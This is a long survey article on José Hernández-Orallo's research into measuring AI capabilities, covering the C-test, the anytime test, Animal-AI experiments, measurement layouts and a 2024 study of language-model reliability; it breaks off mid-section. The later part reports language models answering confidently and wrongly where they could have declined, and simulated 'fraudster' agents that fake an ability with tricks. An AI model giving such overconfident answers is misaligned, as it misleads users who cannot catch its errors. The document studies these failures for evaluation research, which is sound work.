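# José Hernández-Orallo, VRAIN and the measurement of AI capabilities

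## The first tests and "The Measure of All Minds", 1996 to 2017

José Hernández-Orallo is a computer scientist, based in Valencia and Cambridge, who has worked since the late 1990s on how to measure what machines can do. AI research has always had tests, such as chess games, quizzes and exams, but a high score shows only that a system passed that test. A person who plays chess well can also hold a conversation and cross a road, while a chess program may be able to do nothing else. In *Measuring (machine) intelligence universally*, a survey of the field, Hernández-Orallo complained that researchers still lacked proper tools for measuring the cognitive abilities of the systems around them.

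Suppose a tester gives a program forty multiplication problems, ten each with numbers of two, three, four and five digits, and the program gets 10, 9, 5 and 1 of them right. Each problem is an item, and the program's performance is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. If the tester replaces the five-digit items with ten more two-digit ones, performance rises to about 85%, but the program's capability stays the same. Capability is the property of the program itself that explains how it does on many different sets of items. To measure it, the tester needs to know the difficulty of each item, which here is the number of digits. Plotting the probability of success against difficulty gives the characteristic curve, which for this program falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The curve reaches one half at four digits, which is a fair one-number summary of the capability and doesn't depend on the mix of items.

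Hernández-Orallo applies this distinction between capabilities and performance to his own work. He co-authored BIG-bench, a collection of tasks for language models, with very many others. Its title includes the word "capabilities", but he remarks on his web page that they measured only performance.

Difficulty is easy to measure in the multiplication example because it can be read from the digits, but most tasks have no such measure. People who design tests for humans usually call an item hard if many people fail it, but then its difficulty depends on who took the test. In much of his early work, Hernández-Orallo looked for a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the test-takers.

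### Valencia and Cambridge

He joined the Universitat Politècnica de València in 1996. According to Cambridge Advance Online's *Professor José Hernández-Orallo*, his doctorate is in logic and philosophy of science, which may explain why he spent years on definitions before testing anything. The Valencian Government established his institute there, the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (VRAIN), in 2021, long after his research began. VRAIN has more than 176 researchers in eight groups, and its subjects range from language processing to software production, so evaluation is a small part of its work. His colleagues Martínez-Plumed, Ferri, Schellaert, Zhou and Moros-Daval often write papers about evaluation with him.

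He is now on partial leave from his chair in Valencia and is Director of Research at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He also sits on the scientific panel of the European Union's AI Office. In November 2026 he received the Aritmel, Spain's national computing prize, from the country's computing society and the BBVA Foundation. In its announcement, VRAIN (2026) described his aim as looking beyond whether a machine solves a task to the skills it shows, how it generalises and what risks it may pose.

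### Program length as a ruler

The ruler he settled on comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that measures the complexity of an object by the length of the computer programs that produce it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, on a given machine *U*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* print *x*:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

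The string 1010101010101010 has a low complexity for its size because the short program "print 10 eight times" produces it. A program that prints sixteen digits with no pattern has to contain the digits themselves. The definition has a serious practical defect because nobody can compute K in general. A shorter program that is still running might eventually produce the string, and no method can tell in every case whether a program will finish.

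Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, gets round this by charging for running time as well:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

For example, two programs might print the same string. The first is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, so its total is 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30. The second is 25 bits long and runs for 16 steps, so its total is 25 + log₂ 16 = 29. The second program determines the string's Kt because its total is lower, even though the first program is shorter.

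A solver that knows nothing and tries out programs one after another, giving each a growing allowance of time, will reach program *p* after at most about 2^length(p) × time(p) steps. The quantity in the formula is the logarithm of that number, so Kt measures search effort, and each extra bit doubles the work. Looking back in *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) rates this property above the better-known fact that Kt is computable.

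### The C-test

In 1997 David Dowe, of Monash University in Melbourne, and Hajek proposed adding compression problems to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Hernández-Orallo, working independently, proposed replacing the test. With Minaya-Collado in 1998, and again in the 2000 paper "Beyond the Turing Test", he defined intelligence as the ability to comprehend, and comprehension as finding a pattern that accounts for every symbol in the evidence without exceptions. The C in C-test stands for comprehension. Dowe later became his closest collaborator.

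The test looks like an IQ test, in that the examinee sees a series of letters and has to continue it. Hernández-Orallo generated the series by taking a tiny programming language that can express any computation and enumerating its programs from the shortest up. The difficulty of a series, *k*, is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) reprints some examples. At *k* = 9, the series a, d, g, j continues with m. At *k* = 12, a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because two series alternate, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards in steps of two. At *k* = 14, c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d continues with d.

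An old complaint about IQ tests is that any finite series can be continued in endless ways. The C-test addresses this with a requirement that Hernández-Orallo calls unquestionability: a series is included only if no program of comparable length to the shortest one fits the visible letters but continues them differently. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because two equally short programs fit it but continue it differently. One writes the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, so the next letter is c. The other writes a single a and then every letter twice, so the next letter is d. A series such as a, b, c, a passes because every short program that fits it continues with b.

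He then gave the test to people, with items from *k* = 7 to *k* = 14. The designers considered series below that range trivial and those above it very hard. People's results correlated strongly with their scores on ordinary IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) play down this finding in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, calling the procedure "amateur" and adding that many difficult tasks correlate with IQ. Still, the result was encouraging, because a difficulty scale that was not based on human performance had produced a test that ranked people much as psychologists' tests do.

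### A short program passes

The setback came from a third-year undergraduate project at Dowe's own university. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, described a program of about 960 lines of Perl. It used keywords to identify the type of question, then tried a stock of rules, such as arithmetic and geometric progressions, powers and Fibonacci series. It used a word list to help complete words. On twelve IQ tests it averaged 96.27, where the purported human average is about 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and it did worst on tests that relied on general knowledge and language.

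The figure is somewhat inflated, because Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a form the program could read and, for those it could not take at all, such as pictures, credited it with the expected score of a random guess. Still, nobody thought the program intelligent, so its score counted against using such tests to measure machine intelligence. The problem was worse for the C-test, whose items are all of the kind the program was best at. It solved some series of high *k* and could score slightly better than people overall. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote that a "fatal torpedo" had hit the research plan.

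The mathematics of Kt still held. Kt measures the search needed to solve a series from scratch, but a programmer who has looked through a few IQ books has already done much of that search and can give a program the results as ready-made rules. A series that is hard to solve from scratch may therefore be easy for a system built for such series. Success at series completion is a sign of many other abilities in a person, but in the Perl program it reflected only the rules its programmer had written.

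In 2012 the two men responded to Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, who had challenged AI researchers to put their systems through a battery of IQ tests. They agreed that IQ tests were a better idea than chess or quiz shows, but objected that the psychologists could always pick questions that current programs fail, and would have to keep changing them as programs improved. The battery would then work like the distorted letters on a web form, which separate people from software without measuring the intelligence of either.

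Human testing relies on a population. An item is hard if most people miss it, and a test measures general intelligence if it correlates with other tests across people. Machines have no such population, and an "average machine" is meaningless because anyone can write a program that fails the easy items and passes the difficult ones. The correlations found in people don't carry over to machines either. Series completion is closely tied to general intelligence in people, yet a student project can handle it, while software long failed to read distorted letters that people read without thinking. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that difficulty has to come from theory, and that a test for an unknown machine must be universal, meaning valid for a human, an animal or a program. They acknowledged that testing is less efficient when less is known about the subject. *On the universality of cognitive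 tests* (2013) uses the name "universal psychometrics" for a discipline covering every kind of subject.

### The anytime test

By then they had a candidate. Its starting point was a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and which was meant to hold for any system whatever its senses, goals or hardware. Their agent does more than continue a series. It acts in an environment, observes what happens and collects rewards. Its intelligence is its expected total reward in every computable environment, with simple environments counting for more:

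Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(environment)) × expected reward in that environment

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought this definition was one of the broadest available but unusable as a test. It sums over infinitely many environments, lets the agent act forever in each, and depends on K, which cannot be computed. Sampling a few environments at random does not solve the problem, because they estimated that the sixteen or so simplest ones carry about 95% of the weight. Many of those are uninteresting, such as environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does.

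So they replaced K with a version of Kt that counts the environment's slowest response. In every environment, the agent must always be able to affect its future rewards. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and environments must be balanced, so that random behaviour earns zero on average.

The largest change is that the test adapts to the examinee. It begins at complexity 1 with a time slot of one microsecond. After each environment, the complexity level changes from ξ to ξ + ξR/2, where R is the average reward. From level 10, a reward of 0.4 leads to level 12 and a reward of −0.4 to level 8. The time slot grows by half every round. The first rounds are too short for a person to do anything, but after about 34 rounds, which take about two seconds in total, the slot is nearly a second long and human reactions begin to register. No environment comes up twice. The final score is the average reward. The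 test is called "anytime" because the tester can stop whenever they like, though the estimate improves the longer they wait. The proportional step also keeps an agent from gaining by losing on purpose to get back to easy environments, because the negative rewards on the way down count against it.

### People against Q-learning

A first trial followed in 2011, within a small Spanish project that ran from September 2009 to December 2011. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) compared twenty people from a university department with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Each environment was a set of three to nine linked cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved among the cells in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively, and the subject had to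 work out which was which. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that didn't identify either figure. The seven exercises totalled 350 moves, which the researchers chose so that a person could finish in about twenty minutes.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). With only twenty people, this does not prove that the two performed equally, but there was no evidence that humans did better. The results gave more support to the complexity measure, as rewards tended to be lower when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, with a correlation of −0.257 for people and −0.444 for the algorithm.

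The experiment's setup may help explain the humans' result. The researchers had tuned Q-learning on environments of this kind, trying 400 combinations of its settings. They had also simplified the 2010 design considerably: the test did not adapt to the examinee, and they estimated a pattern's complexity by running it through a file compressor. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues list most of these points but did not attribute the result to them. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. Harder environments might not have helped, because people already found the hardest patterns very difficult, and Q-learning gains from longer sessions.

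The reasoning is somewhat circular, because the researchers judged the test by something they already knew but no test had shown, that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. But I find it hard to see what else they could have done. They rightly concluded, as most readers would, that a test does not measure most of what the word intelligence covers if it places a department of academics level with a textbook algorithm.

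One response was to change the environments. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page lists a 2011 paper on the Darwin-Wallace distribution, a more realistic source of environments than short random programs. The idea is to test a mind in the sort of world where minds have evolved, one with other agents in it.

### "The Measure of All Minds"

Hernández-Orallo gathered two decades of this work into a 568-page book, *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). In the preface he replaces the human-centred view with a universal one in which living things are particular cases. He keeps the tools of human psychometrics and animal cognition, but wants to rebuild them on algorithmic foundations. One science of measurement would then cover people, animals, machines and mixed groups of them. In the book he also asks whether a general factor of intelligence could exist across all possible minds,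 and whether one can derive the difficulty of a task from the task alone.

His answer to the second question corrects a weakness in the anytime test, which graded environments by the complexity of their description. He and Dowe had already noticed that an environment with a short description is easy, but one with a long description isn't necessarily hard. A building with ten thousand irregular rooms takes pages to describe, but if the next door on the left always leads towards the exit, anyone can get out. The book therefore defines the difficulty of a task as the difficulty of finding the simplest policy that solves it well enough, measured by Kt. For the letter series, the complexity of the description and the difficulty of the search are the same, since the solution is the program that generates the letters. For most other tasks they differ, and any solution that someone finds sets only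 an upper limit on the difficulty, because a simpler one may turn up later.

The publisher quotes favourable reviews of the book. Detterman, who had issued the IQ challenge, called it a "necessary first step" in uniting research on human and artificial intelligence, and the psychometrician Paul De Boeck thought it essential for his colleagues. But the publisher chose which reviews to quote, and one of them is by Dowe. Bayesian Investor's *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), a blog review with the same title as the book, is less enthusiastic. The reviewer wondered for nearly 200 pages whether to go on, then reached the C-test and was impressed by its objective answers, objective units and almost complete lack of arbitrary cultural bias. The reviewer was then disappointed when the Perl program appeared, and concluded that the best parts of the book come close to the classics of the field, but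 that the whole is sometimes poorly focused and falls well short of its ambition to measure any agent. That seems fair. By 2017 Hernández-Orallo had a theory of difficulty and two tests, but simple programs had matched people on both tests.

Bayesian Investor did take one argument from the book seriously. If each added bit of difficulty doubles the search, then steady gains on a scale measured in those bits require exponentially growing resources, which bears on predictions that AI will improve itself explosively. The reviewer also noted that the argument is limited, because steady gains in measured intelligence don't imply any simple pattern of gains in power over the world.

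### The choice of machine

An older objection to the measure itself is that program length depends on the machine that runs the program. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues restate the standard reply in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (2012). It is a theorem that, for any two universal machines, the complexities they assign to a string differ by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings. This is because one machine can always run an interpreter for the other.

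The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but the items of the C-test have difficulties between 7 and 14, and an interpreter can easily be longer than that. A language with a built-in instruction for alternating two series would make the *k* = 12 example much easier, and might move it below items that now rank as simpler. The theorem allows this because it guarantees agreement only in the long run and doesn't usefully constrain the order of short items. The anytime test has a similar problem, since two machines may give the greatest weight to quite different environments.

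Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say only that these precautions minimised the problem, and Hernández-Orallo never claimed to have removed it. Unquestionability helps because an answer that beats its rivals by a clear margin on one machine is more likely to remain the best answer on another. The correlation with human IQ scores is some evidence that the tiny language was a sensible choice for people, but it can't show that the choice is neutral between people and machines. In 2026, when he introduced a successor to the C-test that uses a language model as its reference machine, Hernández-Orallo called the earlier choice "subjective".

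## From task scores to capabilities: the work with Cambridge, 2017 to 2023

The C-test and the anytime test were attempts to measure intelligence as a whole. Hernández-Orallo's survey *Evaluation in artificial intelligence: from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement* (2017) had a narrower aim. Most AI evaluation is task-oriented, meaning it measures how well a system does the task it was built for. In an early version of the survey, *AI Evaluation* (2014), he divided such tests into three kinds. People judge the system, as in the Turing test; the system works through a benchmark, a fixed collection of problems; or it competes against other systems, as chess programs do. An ability-oriented evaluation instead describes a system by its cognitive abilities, whatever task it was built for.

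Later papers, such as *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), call this approach capability-oriented evaluation. It requires choosing which abilities to measure. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo proposed fourteen, chosen because a system might have one without another. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) are wary of relying on a fixed set of tests. The same tests are unlikely to be fair to both a swarm of firefighting drones and a network that reads medical images, because their settings are so different. They want an evaluation to predict how well a system will do its own tasks, and they want to compare systems by their abilities.

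Hernández-Orallo spent the 2017–18 academic year on sabbatical at CFI and, according to LCFI's *José Hernández-Orallo*, stayed on as an associate fellow. His collaborators in Cambridge included Lucy Cheke from psychology, Marta Halina from history and philosophy of science, and John Burden, an AI researcher at CFI. They drew on psychology for a century of experiments on animals, which cannot explain what they are doing, and on philosophy for ways to infer the hidden causes of behaviour. They used computer science to build simulated worlds and for the statistics to analyse thousands of results.

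### Animal tests in a simulated arena

Psychologists who study animals often hide food in an apparatus that the animal can open only by using the ability being tested. They remove smells and other cues that would let it succeed without that ability, and often count only its first attempt. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) rebuilt such experiments in a small three-dimensional arena with simulated gravity and friction. An agent sees the arena as pixels, can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right, and earns a reward for reaching food.

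The testbed has 300 tasks in twelve categories, each in three slightly different versions. In a detour task, the food may sit in a transparent cylinder open at the sides, so the agent has to move away from the food to get it. In spatial elimination, the agent cannot see the food and has to rule out the places where it cannot be. Object permanence tasks test whether the agent understands that things still exist when they are out of sight, as chicks do within days of hatching. Other categories require the agent to turn down a small reward now for a larger one later, use objects as tools, or carry on after the lights go out.

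The researchers first used the testbed for a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, in 2019. Sixty teams had four months to train an agent. They could practise with the arena and its objects, but the organisers kept the tests secret because animals do not know the tests in advance either (McGill, Beyret and Halina, 2019, *Challenge Accepted*). For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple agent that steers towards pixels the colour of food and away from pixels the colour of harmful objects. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in seven categories. Its last two columns cover only the entrants that beat the simple agent overall.

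| Category | Simple agent | Mean entrant | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Delayed gratification | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Spatial elimination | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

The entrants did poorly on everything that needed more than walking up to visible food. The simple agent, which only heads for food, has no knowledge of gravity, yet it passed two fifths of the gravity tests, more than the average entrant in the table. So a category's name is a poor guide to what its scores measure, even when psychologists have designed the tests. The detour tests were better in this respect, since the simple agent failed all of them.

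Nobody had yet checked that people could pass the tests in this form. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks into online games and gave them to 52 children aged six to ten. The children and 30 of the competition's agents did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children did far better at detours, spatial elimination and object permanence. Both groups did badly at tool use, so the agents' very low scores there may be due as much to the difficulty of these particular tests as to what the agents lacked.

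The environment is still in use. The group has released a third version, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a library of several thousand ready-made experiments. For the journal version, which has the same title, the researchers trained agents with two learning algorithms, Dreamer-v3 and PPO, and ran them on all 900 test configurations. The 2019 winner had also used PPO. Children do better than the best competition agents, but those agents date from 2019, so the finding is no guide to current AI. The tests are also public now, so a high score no longer shows that an agent can handle problems its makers had never seen.

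### Measurement layouts

The group's evaluation projects in these years included RECOG-AI, which *Nature* and *Communications of the ACM* covered, according to Hernández-Orallo's web page. The group also developed a method for separating the abilities that a single test mixes together. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) opens with a test in which food is hidden behind one of three walls, with ramps in the way. An agent that fails may lack object permanence, forget which wall hid the food or be unable to climb the ramps. If it does well on other items that need memory or difficult navigation, it probably lacks object permanence. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation and do it with a statistical model called a measurement layout.

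To build one, experts first annotate every item with its demands, such as how far away the food is or how long it stays out of sight. They then list the properties of the agent that might matter. These are its capabilities, its biases, such as a tendency to turn left, and a level of noise for whatever remains unexplained. Finally they write down a formula for how demands and capabilities together produce success or failure. A typical one is

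success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − demand))

Suppose an agent has a capability of 3 in both navigation and memory. Its chance of meeting a navigation demand of 2 is 0.73, and of meeting a memory demand of 5 is 0.12. If an item makes both demands, the layout multiplies the two chances and gets about 0.09, because navigating well doesn't help an agent that has forgotten where to go. Where one ability can make up for another, the layout adds them instead.

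The tester sees only the results and has to infer the capabilities from them. If the agent fails the item that makes both demands, that fits navigation 3 and memory 3, but it fits navigation 0 and memory 6 equally well, because both profiles give a 0.09 chance of success. Suppose the agent then passes an item that demands only navigation, at level 2. The first profile gave this a chance of 0.73 and the second only 0.12, so if the tester thought the two equally likely before, the first is now about six times as likely as the second. The software compares profiles in this way across the whole possible range, using all the items together. It returns an estimate of each capability with a margin of error, and the tester can put these estimates back into the formula to predict results on new items.

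Burden and colleagues first tried this on 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, using 69 simple tasks. The layout had two capabilities, navigation and vision. An agent called Juohmaru, which passed 54% of the tasks, had an estimated navigation capability of 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08. That is a wide margin, and 69 tasks is a small number. Even so, when the researchers held back a fifth of the tasks, the layout predicted the results better than the agent's average score did, at least for agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks. For agents that nearly always pass or nearly always fail, the average already predicts results well.

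Nobody knows the true abilities of those agents, so for the second trial the researchers split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents with known abilities and simulated their results on a set of object-permanence tests. The other team saw only the results and inferred each agent's abilities from them. Its descriptions were right in about 75% of cases. Its estimates of object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, were typically off by 0.28 across all 30 agents, and by 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. One agent had object permanence mainly in tests with cups. The layout didn't record the type of test, so the second team wrongly concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms.

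The method also missed the agents that the first team called fraudsters, which imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to the place where the food was last visible. This is a serious failure because it repeats the problem with the Perl program that passed IQ tests, where a simple rule produced the right answers and was mistaken for an ability. A layout can include only the explanations that its designers thought of. Both teams also knew the tests and the abilities they were meant to involve, so agents built by strangers would probably be harder to describe.

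The other drawback is that experts have to build each layout by hand and need a large set of items that vary in the right ways. Burden and colleagues consider the need for detailed domain knowledge the biggest challenge. ADeLe, a later method from the group, automates the annotation.

### Abilities from a table of scores

There is a cheaper route, which psychologists have used on people for a century. It needs no annotation, only a table showing how many different subjects did on many different tests. In item response theory, the chance that a system passes an item is

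success = 1 / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

where *a* sets how steeply the curve rises. This is almost the same curve as in a measurement layout, but the difficulty comes from the table. An item is hard if few of the systems passed it. Analysts usually set the average ability to zero, so if ten strong systems join the table, the ability of every earlier system goes down although none of them has changed. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues call such measures "populational". He has used item response theory himself, but Burden and colleagues argue that it suits AI badly because the population of systems changes all the time.

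Factor analysis starts from correlations. If the systems that do well on one arithmetic test also tend to do well on another, a single hidden factor may explain both scores. The analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few factors plus an error, and finds the weights that best fit the table. The researchers then name each factor based on which tests have large weights on it.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation in scores, and named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Larger models did better on all three. Models with instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) did better on reasoning but worse on language modelling,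 a trade-off that a single overall score would have hidden.

The evidence for exactly three factors is thin. The analysis scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, below the usual minimum of 0.90. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample and repeated the work with a method better suited to small samples, which also gave three factors. But the 29 models are not very independent of each other. Seventeen came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and many were different sizes or versions of the same model.

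Ilić and Gignac (2023) got a different result with a much larger sample. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, they analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found one general factor behind all the tests, along with a smaller one for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

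The two results don't contradict each other, because they came from different models and tests. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of next-word prediction, so they couldn't have found a separate factor for it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises a deeper doubt about whether language models form a population at all. Companies may release only the models that test well, the set of models changes quickly, and a model's size affects nearly all its scores. In Kearns's data, an ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, which Kearns takes to be largely a stand-in for size. When Kearns let scores follow an S-shaped curve and entered size separately, two large factors replaced the dominant one, with 41% and 36%. But the curve without the size term gave almost the same result, so the number of large factors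 depended on whether Kearns fitted a line or a curve.

Researchers can check such choices only if they have the data, and for measurement layouts they need the result on every item. In a 2023 article in *Science*, "Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI", Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and fourteen others called on developers to publish results item by item as well as averages. The three-factor study was possible only because the makers of HELM, a large benchmark for language models, had released their results.

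### Systems that keep learning

A measurement layout doesn't depend on which other systems are in the comparison, but it does assume that the system stays the same while it answers the items and afterwards. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, with Hernández-Orallo as a senior author, argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026) that this assumption is failing. Language models already adapt to what came earlier in a conversation. Many products also store memories between conversations, and researchers are working on systems that change their own weights, the numbers set in training, while in use. Two copies of one system may then develop differently with different users. Because a capability then has no fixed value, a measurement at release describes only the starting point.

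Pacchiardi and colleagues instead propose measuring how a system changes as it learns. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories, pausing the learning at intervals to test each copy's capabilities and tendencies. They would then use the records to train a monitor that forecasts how a copy in use will change. This may not work if small differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour. A system may also settle into a bad pattern of behaviour that none of the simulated histories reached, so good results in all of them wouldn't rule one out. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that every general-purpose learning system may have these problems, and want evaluators to find out, starting with the systems already in use.

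Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) measured in *Continual Learning Bench* how much current systems gain from experience, separately from what they could do beforehand. They found that systems often failed to reuse what they had learned, and that special memory systems did worse than keeping earlier material in the model's context, the text available to it while answering. A measurement at release might therefore stay roughly right for some time, but capabilities can also fall. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that language models already get worse at some tasks as a conversation grows longer.

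## Predicting when language models fail, 2022 to 2026

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) defines a reliable system as one whose errors follow a pattern that people can learn and allow for. It uses addition as an example. Early language models could not add 20 and 183, so nobody used them as calculators. A few generations later, models could add fifty-digit numbers and people began to trust them with sums, but a model would then fail at "Add 3913 and 92". The early models were more reliable at addition in this sense, because everyone knew they would fail. The study appeared in *Nature*, and Hernández-Orallo is the last of its six authors.

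### Thirty-two models and five kinds of task

The researchers tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and the strongest was GPT-4. Some were raw, meaning trained only to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often using human feedback, and the researchers call these "shaped-up". Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in both versions, so the researchers could separate the effects of this extra training from those of size.

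| Domain | Task | Items | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | about 1,540 | Human ratings |
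| Transforms | Rework a given text, such as an agenda or a list of drugs | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change |

Carries in an addition and letters in an anagram are different units, so the researchers converted all the difficulty measures to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means that people expect half of the population to fail the item. The anagram "efe" scores 18, "ngiotuq" scores 50 and a jumble of sixteen letters scores 97. Hernández-Orallo had spent years looking for a difficulty measure that didn't depend on people, but this one does so deliberately, because the researchers wanted to know whether a human user can foresee the errors. Most participants were not experts, which pushes some domains towards the top of the scale. For example, naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92.

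The researchers gave each model every item in fifteen wordings, taken from or inspired by textbooks, exams and websites. A program sorted the 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer may be a refusal, an excuse or stray text that doesn't answer the question.

### How more correct answers can mean less reliability

Suppose an old model gets 30 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong. Its successor gets 55 right, avoids 5 and gets 40 wrong. The new model is better by the usual measure, the share of correct answers, but it gives twice as many wrong answers. Of the questions not answered correctly, the share answered wrongly rather than avoided has risen from 20 in 70 (29%) to 40 in 45 (89%). Zhou and colleagues call models with a high share "ultracrepidarian", an old word for people who give opinions on things they know nothing about.

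These figures are invented, but they illustrate the change the researchers found. Shaped-up models gave more correct answers than raw ones, but also more incorrect ones. They avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Among raw models, those trained with more computing power also gave more wrong answers, so the extra training was not the only cause of the increase.

Avoidance rarely increased with difficulty. The models kept answering as the questions got harder, and more of their answers were wrong.

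This measure arguably gives the raw models too much credit, because most of their avoidance was stray text rather than caution. The researchers acknowledge that shaped-up models more often avoided a question by admitting ignorance. They count this as progress, but too little to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. Counting stray text as avoidance still makes sense from the user's side, because users would not mistake it for the answer to an addition problem.

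The study measures difficulty concordance by how closely a model's characteristic curve matches a sharp drop, with success on everything up to some difficulty and failure on everything beyond it. If concordance were perfect, a user would only have to learn where that threshold was. Correct answers became rarer as difficulty rose in almost every case, so human expectations had some value as a guide, but the curves did not show the sharp drop. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones, and no LLaMA model reached 60% even at the lowest difficulty. The only safe region was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

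Shaped-up models were generally more stable under rewording than raw ones, but were still sensitive to wording in places at every level of difficulty. The researchers measured stability by averaging the chance that a correct answer stays correct when the wording changes and the chance that a failure stays a failure. Chances of 0.9 and 0.7, for example, give a stability of 0.8, on a scale from 0.5 to 1 (perfect stability). Some wordings worked better on hard items but produced more errors on easy ones, so a user who tests wordings on a hard problem may pick the wrong one for everyday use.

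### Can people catch the errors?

In a separate experiment, participants saw a model's output and judged whether it was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said that they were unsure. The dangerous mistake, accepting a wrong answer as correct, was rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing the letters. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers to them. According to Futurism, they misjudged the models' answers 10 to 40% of the time. Schellaert concluded in the study's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (AlphaGalileo), that supervision by users is not the solution.

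This is probably the most important part of the study for anyone who relies on a "human in the loop". On the day of publication, Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia objected that the participants were not experts in the subjects they were checking. An accountant checking a model's accounts would presumably do better, but many people ask a model because they don't know the answer.

### Criticism in 2024

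Curto was one of four researchers who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). All four took the findings seriously, but three pointed out that the models were out of date. *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023 and published it in September 2024, two weeks after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers. Pablo Haya, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, tried the paper's examples on an early version of o1 and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, also of the Open University of Catalonia, added that anagrams, long additions and distances between cities are especially hard for language models, and that few people use them for these tasks.

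Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had collected their own examples from o1 and three other recent models. The early version of o1 unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy" when the answer was "yummy". On some of the hardest items it reasoned for more than a minute and a half and then gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. The researchers picked these cases to show failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often o1 failed. Haya's trial was just as informal. These examples are compatible with Haya's findings, since a model can fail much less often and still fail on something easy.

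Kaltenbrunner's point about the tasks is fair for three of the five domains. But the transforms are closer to office work, and the GPT and LLaMA models failed on easy transforms too.

### The finding in late 2026

The models in the study are now outdated, but two recent tests show how much of its claim still holds. One, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), comes from Google researchers including Ryan Burnell, who led the 2023 study of the structure of language model capabilities. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model tries them repeatedly.

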